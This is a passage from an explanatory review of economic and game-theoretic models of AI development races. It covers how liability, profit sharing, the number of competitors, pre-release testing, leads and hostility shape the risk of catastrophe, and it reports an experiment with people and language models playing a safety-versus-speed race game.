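If the losses differ, the condition depends on the difference between them. A leader that would lose 150 while its follower lost 100 would wait until V reached 25 rather than 12.5. Tan proposes to create such a difference through liability. A developer would deposit money and forfeit it if it deployed without a safety certificate. A liability of 2D would raise the race's threshold to the level best for the two states together. Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so the proposal suits smaller disasters better.

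Sharing the prize narrows the gap between first and second place, which is the other factor. Reaching the jointly best threshold would require giving the follower 40% of the prize when D = 100 and almost 49% when D = 1,000. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to share the profits of a successful AGI. This is practical in that the winner pays out of its gains, but rivals would have to trust the winner to keep its promise.

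If the risk depends on who leads, a larger disaster can speed up the race. Suppose a state puts the risk from its own system at 20% and from its rival's at 30%. With D = 100, deploying first reduces its expected disaster loss by 10, which offsets the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium" and concludes that a limited AI accident might make such states hurry. Under the same formula, a larger disaster makes a state more cautious if it thinks its rival is the safer developer. With the two risks swapped, the state's threshold would be 29 at D = 100 and 157 at D = 1,000.

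The lower risk of a later release can justify waiting only if the wait is long enough. Suppose V = 20 and another month of research would cut p from 20% to 19%, but the rival would then deploy first. Disaster aside, deploying now is worth 6 and following is worth nothing. Waiting a month reduces the expected disaster loss by 1% of D, so a state should wait if D is above 600. If the rival could deploy the next day, the wait would cut the risk by only a thirtieth as much, and D would have to exceed 18,000. If the rival could respond instantly, no finite D would be large enough. Tan's result therefore depends heavily on how quickly a rival can exploit a delay.

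The value of a pause also depends on what the rival does with the time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that both lose all future profits in a disaster, as in Tan's model, but they find an equilibrium in which firms that are level with each other pause while capabilities are only moderately ahead of safety, and race when that gap is larger. A pause is worthwhile because the other firm pauses too, which gives safety research time to catch up. Under some conditions, though, racing remains an equilibrium despite the shared risk, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology.

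### More competitors

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a conclusion like Tan's by looking at the number of firms. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

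Beyond a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects a net loss from achieving AGI. Suppose the winner gains 100 if it succeeds, and every firm loses 200 in a disaster. If the risk of disaster is 25%, a firm that achieves AGI first can expect to gain 25. If more competition raises the risk to 40%, it can expect to lose 20. But a firm that stays out while another achieves AGI can expect to lose 80, so it is still better to take part. Dziuda explained in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they were in the market, so they might as well try to win.

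Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the same critical number, plausibly because firms that expect to gain from AGI have something to protect. With more firms than that, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding safety commitments and a cautious public project can each improve matters in some conditions.

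Gan also finds that more companies make the race riskier, although in his model each new company brings its own computing. Two companies put 11% of their computing into capability research, three put in 50%, and four reach the 95% limit. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then to 81%. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company instead adds its own danger, companies may do less research as their number grows beyond three, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five companies.

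In Gan's model, all the losers get the same reward, so there is no race for second place. Such a race can delay the first release in preemption games, and its absence may be one reason why Gan finds a more consistent effect of the number of competitors.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race between them. In a stag hunt, a kind of coordination game, each side does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. An agreement to hold back needs mutual trust in a stag hunt, and in a prisoner's dilemma it also needs some way to remove the advantage of cheating.

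Abraham and colleagues find that the race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Their two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and if either accelerates, both lose c to the added danger. If the rival accelerates, a country loses c at either pace, so c doesn't affect its choice, just as D doesn't in Tan's model. If the rival does not, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c, where x is a careful country's chance of beating an accelerating rival and A and B are the values of first and second place. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a coordination game if c is larger. With A = 100 and B = 0, the two are equal at c = 10 if a careful country would still win 40% of the time, and at c = 50 if it would always lose.

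A profitable market for unfinished systems can raise the dividing line, making restraint harder to sustain. In Han and colleagues' example, an unsafe developer earns 1.4 more per round than it would if both were safe. If a country that accelerates alone has the same advantage until AGI arrives, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, Abraham and colleagues' formula raises the line by 1.4 × 9, from 10 to 22.6. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. In its analysis, new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes all worsen the situation, but existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

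A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that people are wrong to describe the race that way. It answers the writer Hunter Ash, who had claimed that deterrence requires a chance of doom "well north of 50%". In the post's model, nothing happens if neither side builds a superintelligence. If only one side does, it wins unless it loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. Building alone is then better than mutual restraint only if the disaster probability is below

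value of winning / (value of winning + loss from disaster).

The race is a stag hunt if the chance of disaster is above 50% when a disaster is as bad as winning is good, above 10% when it is nine times as bad, and above 1% when it is 99 times as bad. These thresholds don't depend on how bad it is to lose, because a side can't lose the race if neither side builds or if it is the only one building.

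The two models differ mainly in how they define restraint. Both sides stop in the post, while in Abraham and colleagues' model both continue more carefully and one still finishes second, so the reward for second place matters. The next table applies both definitions to a case in which winning is worth 100, a disaster means a loss of 900, and a side that rushes alone always wins. The middle columns show the risk below which a side does better by rushing when its rival shows restraint. The last column assumes a 20% risk and shows how sure a side must be that its rival will stop for stopping to be the better choice.

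| Payoff from losing | If restraint means stopping | If restraint means going more slowly | Confidence needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 29% |
| −100 | 10% | 10% | 44% |
| −400 | 10% | 25% | 67% |

The post is right that a prisoner's dilemma isn't inevitable, and Abraham and colleagues agree. But the post's finding that the harm from losing is irrelevant holds only when developers stop completely. If they instead take more time over safety, a more hostile winner can turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Even with a complete stop, a more hostile winner increases the harm from misplaced trust.

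People also disagree about the values that leaders put on winning and on disaster. The post argues that the views of the AI company heads Dario Amodei and Elon Musk leave room for an agreement, since both have put the risk at 10% or more. A commenter objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning very highly. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate the private benefits of being first and underestimate the risks. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate either value, but they expect countries to keep accelerating until they recognise the danger and can verify each other's restraint.

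## What the extra time buys

A delay makes a system safer only if someone learns something during it. A developer can use the time to test its own system, or wait for general knowledge about safety to advance, which also helps developers that did not wait. It can also watch what happens when a rival releases, but this means letting the rival go first. Choi and colleagues combine testing and watching in one model and show that competition can make firms release too early or hold back too long.

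### One firm with a test

In the simplest version, a single firm can release its system in period one, in period two, or never. The system is unsafe with probability p. A safe system earns 100 per period. An unsafe one causes a disaster in the period it is released and costs the firm a liability L. The firm then withdraws it and loses nothing more.

A firm that waits can test its system during period one. The test never condemns a safe system, and it catches an unsafe one with probability a, its accuracy. Suppose that L is also 100 and both periods count equally. Then

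release now: 200 × (1 − p) − 100 × p

test first: 100 × (1 − p) − 100 × p × (1 − a).

Releasing now is better when p < 1/(1 + a). With a 90% accurate test, the firm skips testing at any risk below 53%. If the test is less than 50% accurate, the firm never tests, and releases when the risk is below two thirds. It accepts such high risks partly because a disaster costs it only one period's profit, and partly because a release is a perfect test and the firm can still withdraw afterwards.

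### The gain from going early

With two firms, each gets half the market if they release together, and pays half the liability if its system is unsafe. If one releases first and its system proves safe, it keeps the first-mover share m of the market when the other joins in period two. Each firm sees whether its rival's released system is safe, but not its rival's test results.

The two systems may also have similar flaws. Choi and colleagues measure this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the risks are independent and 1 if the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. The chance that both are safe is (1 − p) × (1 − p + ρp).

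Suppose first that tests are perfect. A firm that waits then never releases an unsafe system, so the order of release affects period-two profits only if both systems are safe. In that case the leader gets m instead of one half:

gain from early entry = 100 × (chance that both are safe) × (m − 1/2).

A firm whose rival releases early loses the same amount by waiting. It weighs this loss against the expected result of selling an untested system in period one, which is 100 × (1 − 2p), a loss when p is above 0.5. A firm bears the whole expected loss if it releases alone and half if its rival releases too.

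If the gain from early entry exceeds the whole loss, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If the gain is between half the loss and all of it, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to, a situation that Choi and colleagues attribute to the "fear of missing out". One firm's extra share comes out of the other's, so the two firms together gain nothing from early entry. At any p above 0.5, they would earn more if both waited.

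### A case in numbers

The payoffs are more complicated when tests are imperfect, but they are still easy to calculate if the two systems share all their flaws (ρ = 1). The next table uses m = 0.75, a risk of 57% and a test accuracy of 90%.

| A firm's expected profit | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| **Test first** | 10.8 | 16.1 |

For example, a firm that releases alone has a 43% chance of earning 100 and then 75, and a 57% chance of losing 100, so its expected payoff is 18.3. Releasing has the higher expected payoff whether the other firm tests or releases, so both firms release and get 14.5, although each would get 16.1 if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma over whether to take the time to test, and Choi and colleagues call the outcome a race to the bottom.

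Now raise the risk to 63% and lower the accuracy to 75%:

| A firm's expected profit | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| **Test first** | 9.3 | 4.7 |

Here testing earns a firm more in both columns. Each firm would prefer its rival to release, because it would then learn whether its own system is safe without releasing it. So both test and together earn 9.4, when they would earn 11 if at least one of them released. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It is a form of free-riding, because the firm that releases takes a risk to produce knowledge that both can use.

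The thresholds below come from the paper's formulas for ρ = 1, again with m = 0.75.

| Test accuracy | Early release is best for the pair below p = | A firm releases even if its rival waits below p = | A firm releases if its rival does below p = | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | Too little release from 0.62 to 0.64 |
| 82% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Practically none |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | Premature release from 0.55 to 0.58, and possible up to 0.60 |
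| 100% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | Premature release from 0.50 to 0.56, and possible up to 0.60 |

### From rushing to holding back

When Choi and colleagues allow for every combination of test accuracy and correlation, the kind of mistake depends on the risk. With m = 0.75, premature release can occur at risks between 50% and 60%, and too little release between 60% and 73%. Above 73% competition causes no distortion. (This classification assumes that when two equilibria exist, the firms manage to reach the one that is better for both. If they do not, fear of missing out can cause premature release in part of the middle range too.)

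At lower risks, both systems have a fair chance of being safe, so a lead is likely to be worth something in period two, and the expected loss from an early release is small. As the risk rises, a lead becomes less valuable and the expected loss grows. Watching a rival becomes the better way to learn, so each firm prefers the other to go first. Above a risk of 73%, an early release is so likely to end badly that even two firms acting as one would test first.

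The boundary between rushing and excessive waiting is p = 2m/(1 + 2m). If a firm's rival is releasing an identical system, the firm can join in and get half of both periods' profits if the systems are safe and half the liability if they are not. If it waits, it gets a share 1 − m of period two's profits. Joining in is better when m × (1 − p) > p/2, which gives this boundary. It rises from 55% at m = 0.6 to 64% at m = 0.9, so a stronger first-mover advantage turns some cases of excessive waiting into cases of rushing.

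### Similar systems and better tests

Many AI products are adaptations of a few underlying models, so they may well have similar flaws. In Choi and colleagues' model, similarity strengthens the rush to release when the risk is fairly low. If the risks are independent, one of the two systems often fails, and the survivor gets the whole market even if it was released second. Similar systems tend to survive together, so the first to be released benefits from its larger market share. With perfect tests and m = 0.75, independent systems lead to premature release at risks from 50% to 53%, and possibly up to 55%. For identical systems, these upper limits are 56% and 60%.

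The same similarity makes a rival's release more informative. Suppose that p is 55%, a firm's own system has passed a 90% accurate test, and its rival's system has just caused a disaster. With ρ = 0.5, the firm should put its own risk at 26% and still release. With ρ = 0.9, it should put the risk at 68% and stay out. Firms with similar systems therefore have more to gain from watching each other, and at higher risks this makes them hold back. Firms hold back somewhat even when the risks are independent, because a firm that waits may gain the whole market if its rival's system fails.

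More accurate tests have a mixed effect because they change which choice is best for the firms more than they change the firms' behavior. When the risk is 57% and the firms' systems are identical, early release is best for the pair if the test is less than 87% accurate. Between 87% and 94%, both firms would earn more if they tested first, but both release early. Only above 94% can they settle on waiting, and a firm that expects its rival to release early will still do the same. Because the systems are identical, the firm learns everything about its own system from its rival's release, so the accuracy of its test doesn't affect this decision.

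### Who pays for a disaster

Risks of 50% or more, which may seem unrealistic for a decision to release, result from setting the liability L equal to one period's profit. If L is nine times that profit, the thresholds for perfect tests and identical systems fall from 0.50, 0.56 and 0.60 to 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. The pattern is the same, but the risks are ones a company might plausibly accept.

The best choice for the two firms can still be too risky for everyone else. Choi and colleagues show that private and social incentives match when a firm's liability equals society's loss divided by 1 + C, where C is consumers' benefit per unit of profit. If C = 1 and a disaster costs society 20 times one period's profit, the liability should be ten times that profit. If the liability is only one period's profit, a lone firm with a perfect test will skip the test whenever the risk of disaster is below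 50%, while society would want the test at any risk above 9%.

The fear of missing out depends on a more doubtful assumption, that a firm's liability halves when its rival is also in the market. That is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of customers. If the maker of each unsafe system were instead liable for the full amount, a firm with an identical system would join a releasing rival only if p were below 0.43, rather than below 0.60. A rival's release would then discourage a firm from following immediately.

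Even with liability set correctly, Choi and colleagues would try to reduce the first-mover advantage and the similarity between systems. Their proposals include public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These models could weaken a leader's hold on the market, but if many companies built on the same one, their systems would also become more alike. Choi and colleagues accept that such measures may be too weak, in which case direct regulation of risky releases may be justified.

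### Learning when there is no rival

Without a race, the value of waiting depends mainly on how society learns about harm and whether it can change course. Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) models a single planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. (Gans and Gan, who modelled the three-company race, are different economists.) Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, with probability p, a damage d larger than b.

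In one version, society learns whether AI is harmful only by using it. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in period one equals the share of society that has adopted it. In the other version, a laboratory finds the harm with a fixed probability, however many people use AI. The next table shows the best level of adoption in period one for both versions, with b = 1, d = 4, equal weight on the two periods and a 50% chance that the laboratory finds the harm.

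| How society learns | p = 20% | p = 28% |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | Full | None |
| From use, adoption reversible | Full | Full |
| From use, adoption irreversible | 67% | 43% |
| In a laboratory, adoption reversible | Full | None |
| In a laboratory, adoption irreversible | None | None |

When learning comes from use and society can reverse its decision, it should fully adopt the technology if

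b − p × d + (1 − p) × b > 0,

which here means p below 40%. Without learning, the limit would be 25%. (The January 2024 version of the paper prints a threshold with a wrong sign, but its proof leads to this one.) Between those figures, society expects a loss in period one and accepts it in order to find out whether to continue. A pause would bring it no closer to knowing.

If the risk is between about 29% and 40%, society should adopt the technology everywhere at once if adoption is reversible, and nowhere if it is irreversible. At risks just below that range, such as 28%, society should still try an irreversible technology on a partial scale. At a risk of 20%, adopting immediately has a positive expected value, but if adoption is permanent, waiting to learn from laboratory research has a higher one.

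The case for learning from use is weaker for catastrophes, even when society can withdraw the technology afterwards. If the damage is 1,000 times the yearly benefit rather than four times, and each period lasts a year, the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.1% without learning to 0.2% with it. Withdrawal prevents a second year of damage but not the first. If the harm takes years to appear, an uneventful first period is also weak evidence of safety. In Choi and colleagues' model, an unsafe system always causes a disaster at once. If it instead had an even chance of failing in period one, a rival's clean record would lower a firm's estimate of the chance that an identical system is unsafe from 57% to only 40%.

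Gans expects laboratories to work best for products that behave much the same in tests and in use, such as drugs or building materials, and less well for harms that depend on how people respond, such as students losing motivation. He also notes that countries can learn from one another's adoption, which gives each a reason to leave the experiment to others. The same free-riding makes firms hold back in Choi and colleagues' model.

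### Gradual adoption and trials before approval

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study learning that comes with time alone. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when technical progress is faster. Rapid progress puts most of the benefits and most of the potential damage in the future, so society gives up relatively little by using the technology sparingly while learning.

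Gans points out that the advice to wait depends on people being able to learn about a system's harms without using it. If only use can reveal a harm, waiting also delays its discovery. A limited trial is a compromise, and in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out how large it should be. Suppose a million people might use a system, and a trial with 100,000 users would be certain to produce useful information. If the chance of learning rises with the square root of the trial's size, a trial with 25,000 users has a 50% chance of doing so.

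The best trial size depends on the value of the information to each potential user, divided by the expected net harm of exposing one more person now. If that ratio is 0.1, the paper's formula gives a trial of 25,000 people. A developer that puts the ratio at 0.2, because it is optimistic or ignores harm to others, would choose 100,000.

Making developers pay for the damage does not fully solve the problem if they are too optimistic. Suppose a system brings in 100, the regulator expects it to do 120 of damage, and the developer expects 60. The developer will release the system even if it must pay for all the damage that occurs. A tax set in advance could correct for this only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers would have a reason to feign pessimism to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first allows either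 full release or a trial with a capped number of users, and then uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a developer limiting a release to learn about risks.

Their model has a single developer, so nobody can take its market during the trial. It also handles irreversible releases poorly. It represents them by giving the second period no weight, so the only choice is to permit or forbid the system. This makes the information from a trial worthless by assumption, whereas in Gans's model a partial trial can be the best choice even when adoption is permanent.

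A cap on users also protects the public only against harm that grows with the number of users, as it does in this model. If a single copy of a system could cause a global disaster, a trial with 25,000 users might be as dangerous as a full release, and developers could safely learn about the system only before anyone outside used it.

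## How being ahead or behind changes the willingness to wait

A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend just under six months on testing and still release first. A developer that is behind has no such spare time, since each extra month of safety work puts it another month behind.

### Spending a lead

How long a lead lasts depends on how the developer spends it. A six-month test uses up a six-month lead completely. If care instead slows all of the remaining work, let R be the time that work would take at full speed and L the lead. A careful leader then needs R × s, while a rival at full speed needs R + L, so the leader stays ahead as long as

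R < L / (s − 1).

With a lead of L = 6 months and a slowdown factor of s = 1.5, the leader can be careful for the last 12 months' worth of work, which then takes 18 months. At s = 2, the lead covers only the last 6 months' worth, and at s = 1.1 it covers the last five years' worth. The United States would face the same limit if it slowed its own developers while China did not.

A leader often has good reason to use the whole lead. In the earlier example of a lone developer, the risk started at 30% and fell by about 39% a year, and the best wait at a 5% discount rate was 2.4 years. A developer with the same risks and a lead shorter than 2.4 years should wait until just before its rival arrives, if first place is worth much more than second. Waiting lowers the risk to 23% with a six-month lead and to 11% with a two-year lead.

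The developer most tempted to skip precautions is one that is behind and can win only by skipping them. Being behind does not by itself make a developer reckless, because if it will come second anyway, being careful only delays its payoff.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give a formal version of spending a lead. They generalise the race of Armstrong and colleagues, in which performance is capability minus safety, so their lead is a lead in capability rather than time. When both states know each other's capability and the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is

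lead / hostility,

up to a maximum of 1. Hostility, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much a state loses if its rival succeeds instead.

If the lead is 0.3 and hostility is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard chooses 0.2. The leader's extra safety uses up its entire lead, so it barely wins. The laggard could overtake by going slightly below 0.2, but its system would then work safely only about 20% of the time, for a payoff of about 0.2. Losing gives it the same payoff, because the leader succeeds half the time and the laggard still gets 0.4 when that happens. If the two states are level, neither has a lead to use on safety, so both choose zero safety and disaster is certain.

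### A race in which the laggard can catch up

That game happens all at once, so neither state can wait and learn. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let knowledge grow randomly over time. Two states compete to be the first to use a dangerous new technology successfully, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level, whatever its rival does, so the laggard may catch up with the leader or overtake it.

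In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most capable version of the technology that its knowledge allows. At level 2, it can instead deploy an older, less capable version that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can win without risk, so it may wait in the hope of reaching that level. If a deployment neither wins nor causes a disaster, the race continues. Winning gives a state a utility of 0, losing gives it −e, where e is the hostility between the states, and a disaster gives each state −1. Since e is below 1, both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

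Position affects this choice through the chance of losing by waiting. If a state has a 25% chance of advancing in each period and nobody deploys early, a state that starts at level 2 against a rival at level 1 wins 79% of the time. Now suppose that e = 0.6 and that a single attempt would end the race half the time, through either victory or disaster. If its rival is waiting, a state should make the attempt when the risk of disaster is below

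0.5 × (chance of losing by waiting) × 0.6.

The limit is 6% for the leader, 15% for either of two level states, and 24% for the laggard. Catching up therefore makes a state less willing to take risks. It also makes the same version of the technology safer in that state's hands.

### When a close race is safer

Stafford and colleagues compare a race with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1 to a tie at level 2. The next table uses values from one of their examples. The older version carries a 1% risk of disaster for a state at level 2 and an 11% risk for the laggard, which has no newer version available. Each attempt with the older version has a 14% chance of ending the race, and knowledge has only a 1% chance of advancing each period.

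| Hostility e | What the states do | Chance of disaster with a gap | Chance of disaster in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Both wait for mastery | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | States at level 2 deploy the older version, and a laggard waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | The laggard deploys too | 41% | 6.8% |

The laggard starts to gamble when hostility, e, reaches about 0.79. Each of its attempts has an 11% chance of disaster and only a 3% chance of victory, but a laggard that waits is almost certain to lose. Compared with losing, a disaster leaves it 1 − e worse off and a victory leaves it e better off, so it gambles once 0.03 × e exceeds 0.11 × (1 − e). With a 10% chance of disaster and a 40% chance of victory, a hostility of 0.2 would be enough. A laggard whose system has practically no chance of winning waits however hostile the states are.

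The general result has the same three cases. At very low hostility, nobody takes a risk. At moderate hostility, or when the laggard's technology is weak, a tie is riskier than a gap, though the difference is negligible in this example. When hostility is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to win, a gap is riskier, so the risk falls if the laggard catches up.

This contradicts the previous model, where a tie was the worst case. The models differ in what a state tied with its rival can gain by holding back. In the one-shot race of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a tied state that keeps up its safety loses to a rival that does not. In the model with growing knowledge, a tied state that holds back has an even chance of mastering the technology first. Close races are therefore most dangerous when developers learn little by waiting, or when a rival's untested system is good enough to win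 at once.

Stafford and colleagues point out that other countries could lower the risk either by helping a capable laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They don't recommend either as a general policy. Reducing hostility is safer advice, because in their model more hostility never makes the race less dangerous, while a narrower gap can make it more or less dangerous.

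### When safer technology makes the race riskier

The difference in risk between the newest and older versions measures how severe the trade-off between safety and performance is. Making the newest version safer reduces the danger of each deployment, but it can also lead states to deploy a version they had been avoiding.

The table follows another of the paper's examples, which starts with one state ahead of the other. Hostility is 0.3, knowledge has a 25% chance of advancing each period, and the older version carries a 5% risk if a state at level 2 deploys it.

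| Risk of deploying the newest version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both always deploy their newest version | 11% |
| 16% | The same | 17% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the older version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both deploy the newest | 9% |
| 25% | Both wait; if they draw level, both deploy the older version | 4% |

A safety advance that cut the newest version's risk from 25% to 16% would therefore raise the chance of disaster from 4% to 17%. Even cutting that risk almost to 5% would leave the chance of disaster slightly above the original 4%. With hostility at 0.6, the laggard deploys its newest version at risks up to about 31%, so the same advance from 25% to 16% changes nobody's choice and lowers the chance of disaster.

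These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium. At a risk of 18%, two states that expect each other to rush can also end up always deploying their newest versions, with a 19% chance of disaster. Stafford and colleagues find a similar rise and fall in the overall risk even when level 3 is dangerous, so the reversal does not require a completely safe stage. This pattern is a reason to check whether a partial safety advance would change what developers are willing to release. It is a poor argument against safety research in a race where everyone already deploys their most capable system.

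### Knowing where the rival stands

So far, each state has known the other's position. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with a race in which each state knows only its own capability. Openness makes the race safer when it reveals a wide gap, because the laggard stops trying to win and the leader can be safe without much risk of losing. When it reveals a narrow gap, both sides cut safety. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is, measured by a number that is 0 when winning is pure luck and rises as a small lead matters more. In their main example, with a hostility of 0.9, openness is riskier than secrecy when this number is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. At 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. They illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 hurried the American satellite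 programme, while secrecy about missiles led the United States to overestimate the Soviet arsenal. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they do not test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit it.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people respond to a rival's moves and position. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

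Each player ran a company in the round-based race with an uncertain finish, with s = 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Players saw each other's previous move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner that had been unsafe in every round, and half that for a winner that had been unsafe in half of them. Losers kept their small earnings from each round and faced no setback.

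Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both groups (p = 1 after correction for multiple comparisons). They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

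The first result is surprising given how much money was at stake in the game. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always safe can expect 59 units each, compared with 6.8 if both are always unsafe. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour differed from their predictions. Its members were unsafe 64% of the time, more than in either of the other groups (p = 0.049 for each comparison). But 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

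The findings in the paper's title come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after the main hypotheses had failed. These analyses use logistic regression, in which a coefficient of 0.6 multiplies the odds of an unsafe move by e^0.6, or about 1.8. That would raise a player's chance of an unsafe move from 50% to about 65%.

| Predictor of an unsafe move | Simple model | With interactions | With interactions and first move | Preregistered type of model |
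|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step further ahead | 0.106 (p < 0.1) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Own last move was unsafe | 0.022 (not significant) | −0.173 (not significant) | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |
| Own first move was unsafe | – | – | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | – |

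The response to the rival is the most reliable of these. It is positive in every version, but in the preregistered type of model it is much smaller and just misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold. That model gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play, which may absorb some of the players' influence on each other. A player's first move also predicts its later ones, but this association weakens from 0.291 (p < 0.05) to 0.217 when the analysis includes the rival's moves and the state of the race.

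The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the simple model the sign is the wrong way round, with players who are ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe. The negative coefficients in the other columns apply only when both players were safe in the previous round. Adding up the terms of the third model gives the effect of each further step of lead in the other cases:

| Previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead |
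|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.078 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.170 |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 |

Being behind goes with more unsafe play mainly when both players have just been safe. Even then, a lead of half a step lowers a typical player's chance of an unsafe move only from about 56% to 52%. The positive figures, which link being ahead to more unsafe play, may partly reflect selection, since players who like unsafe moves tend to get ahead by making them. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions do not isolate causes.

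The rules also give trailing players a reason to be unsafe that has little to do with fear. An unsafe round earns 1.4 units more than a safe one, and only winners can suffer a setback. A player who is sure to lose should therefore be unsafe in every remaining round, since it earns more without risking a setback. When the maximum risk is high, a player can also protect its small earnings by staying behind on purpose. In a real race, falling behind would not protect a player from its own accidents, let alone from a catastrophe that struck everyone.

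Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies to the results. The model reproduces the general pattern across the groups, but it fits best with very weak imitation (β = 0.01) and frequent random changes of strategy. At that strength, a player has only a 62% chance of copying someone who earns 50 units more. The fit therefore modestly supports the idea that people were following the model's strategies.

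### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, has language models play the same two-player game and compares them with the people above. It tests seven models from three companies, most of them small and inexpensive, with 60 players per model. Each model played against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

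The paper reports results by maximum risk for five of the models. The first row shows the human figures from the second round on, and the last row shows the evolutionary model's prediction when imitation is strong.

| Share of unsafe moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
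| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The Gemini models respond to risk far more than people do, while the two GPT models hardly respond. Claude Opus 5 comes closest to a sharp switch, choosing unsafe moves in almost every decision at 10% risk and almost none at 90%.

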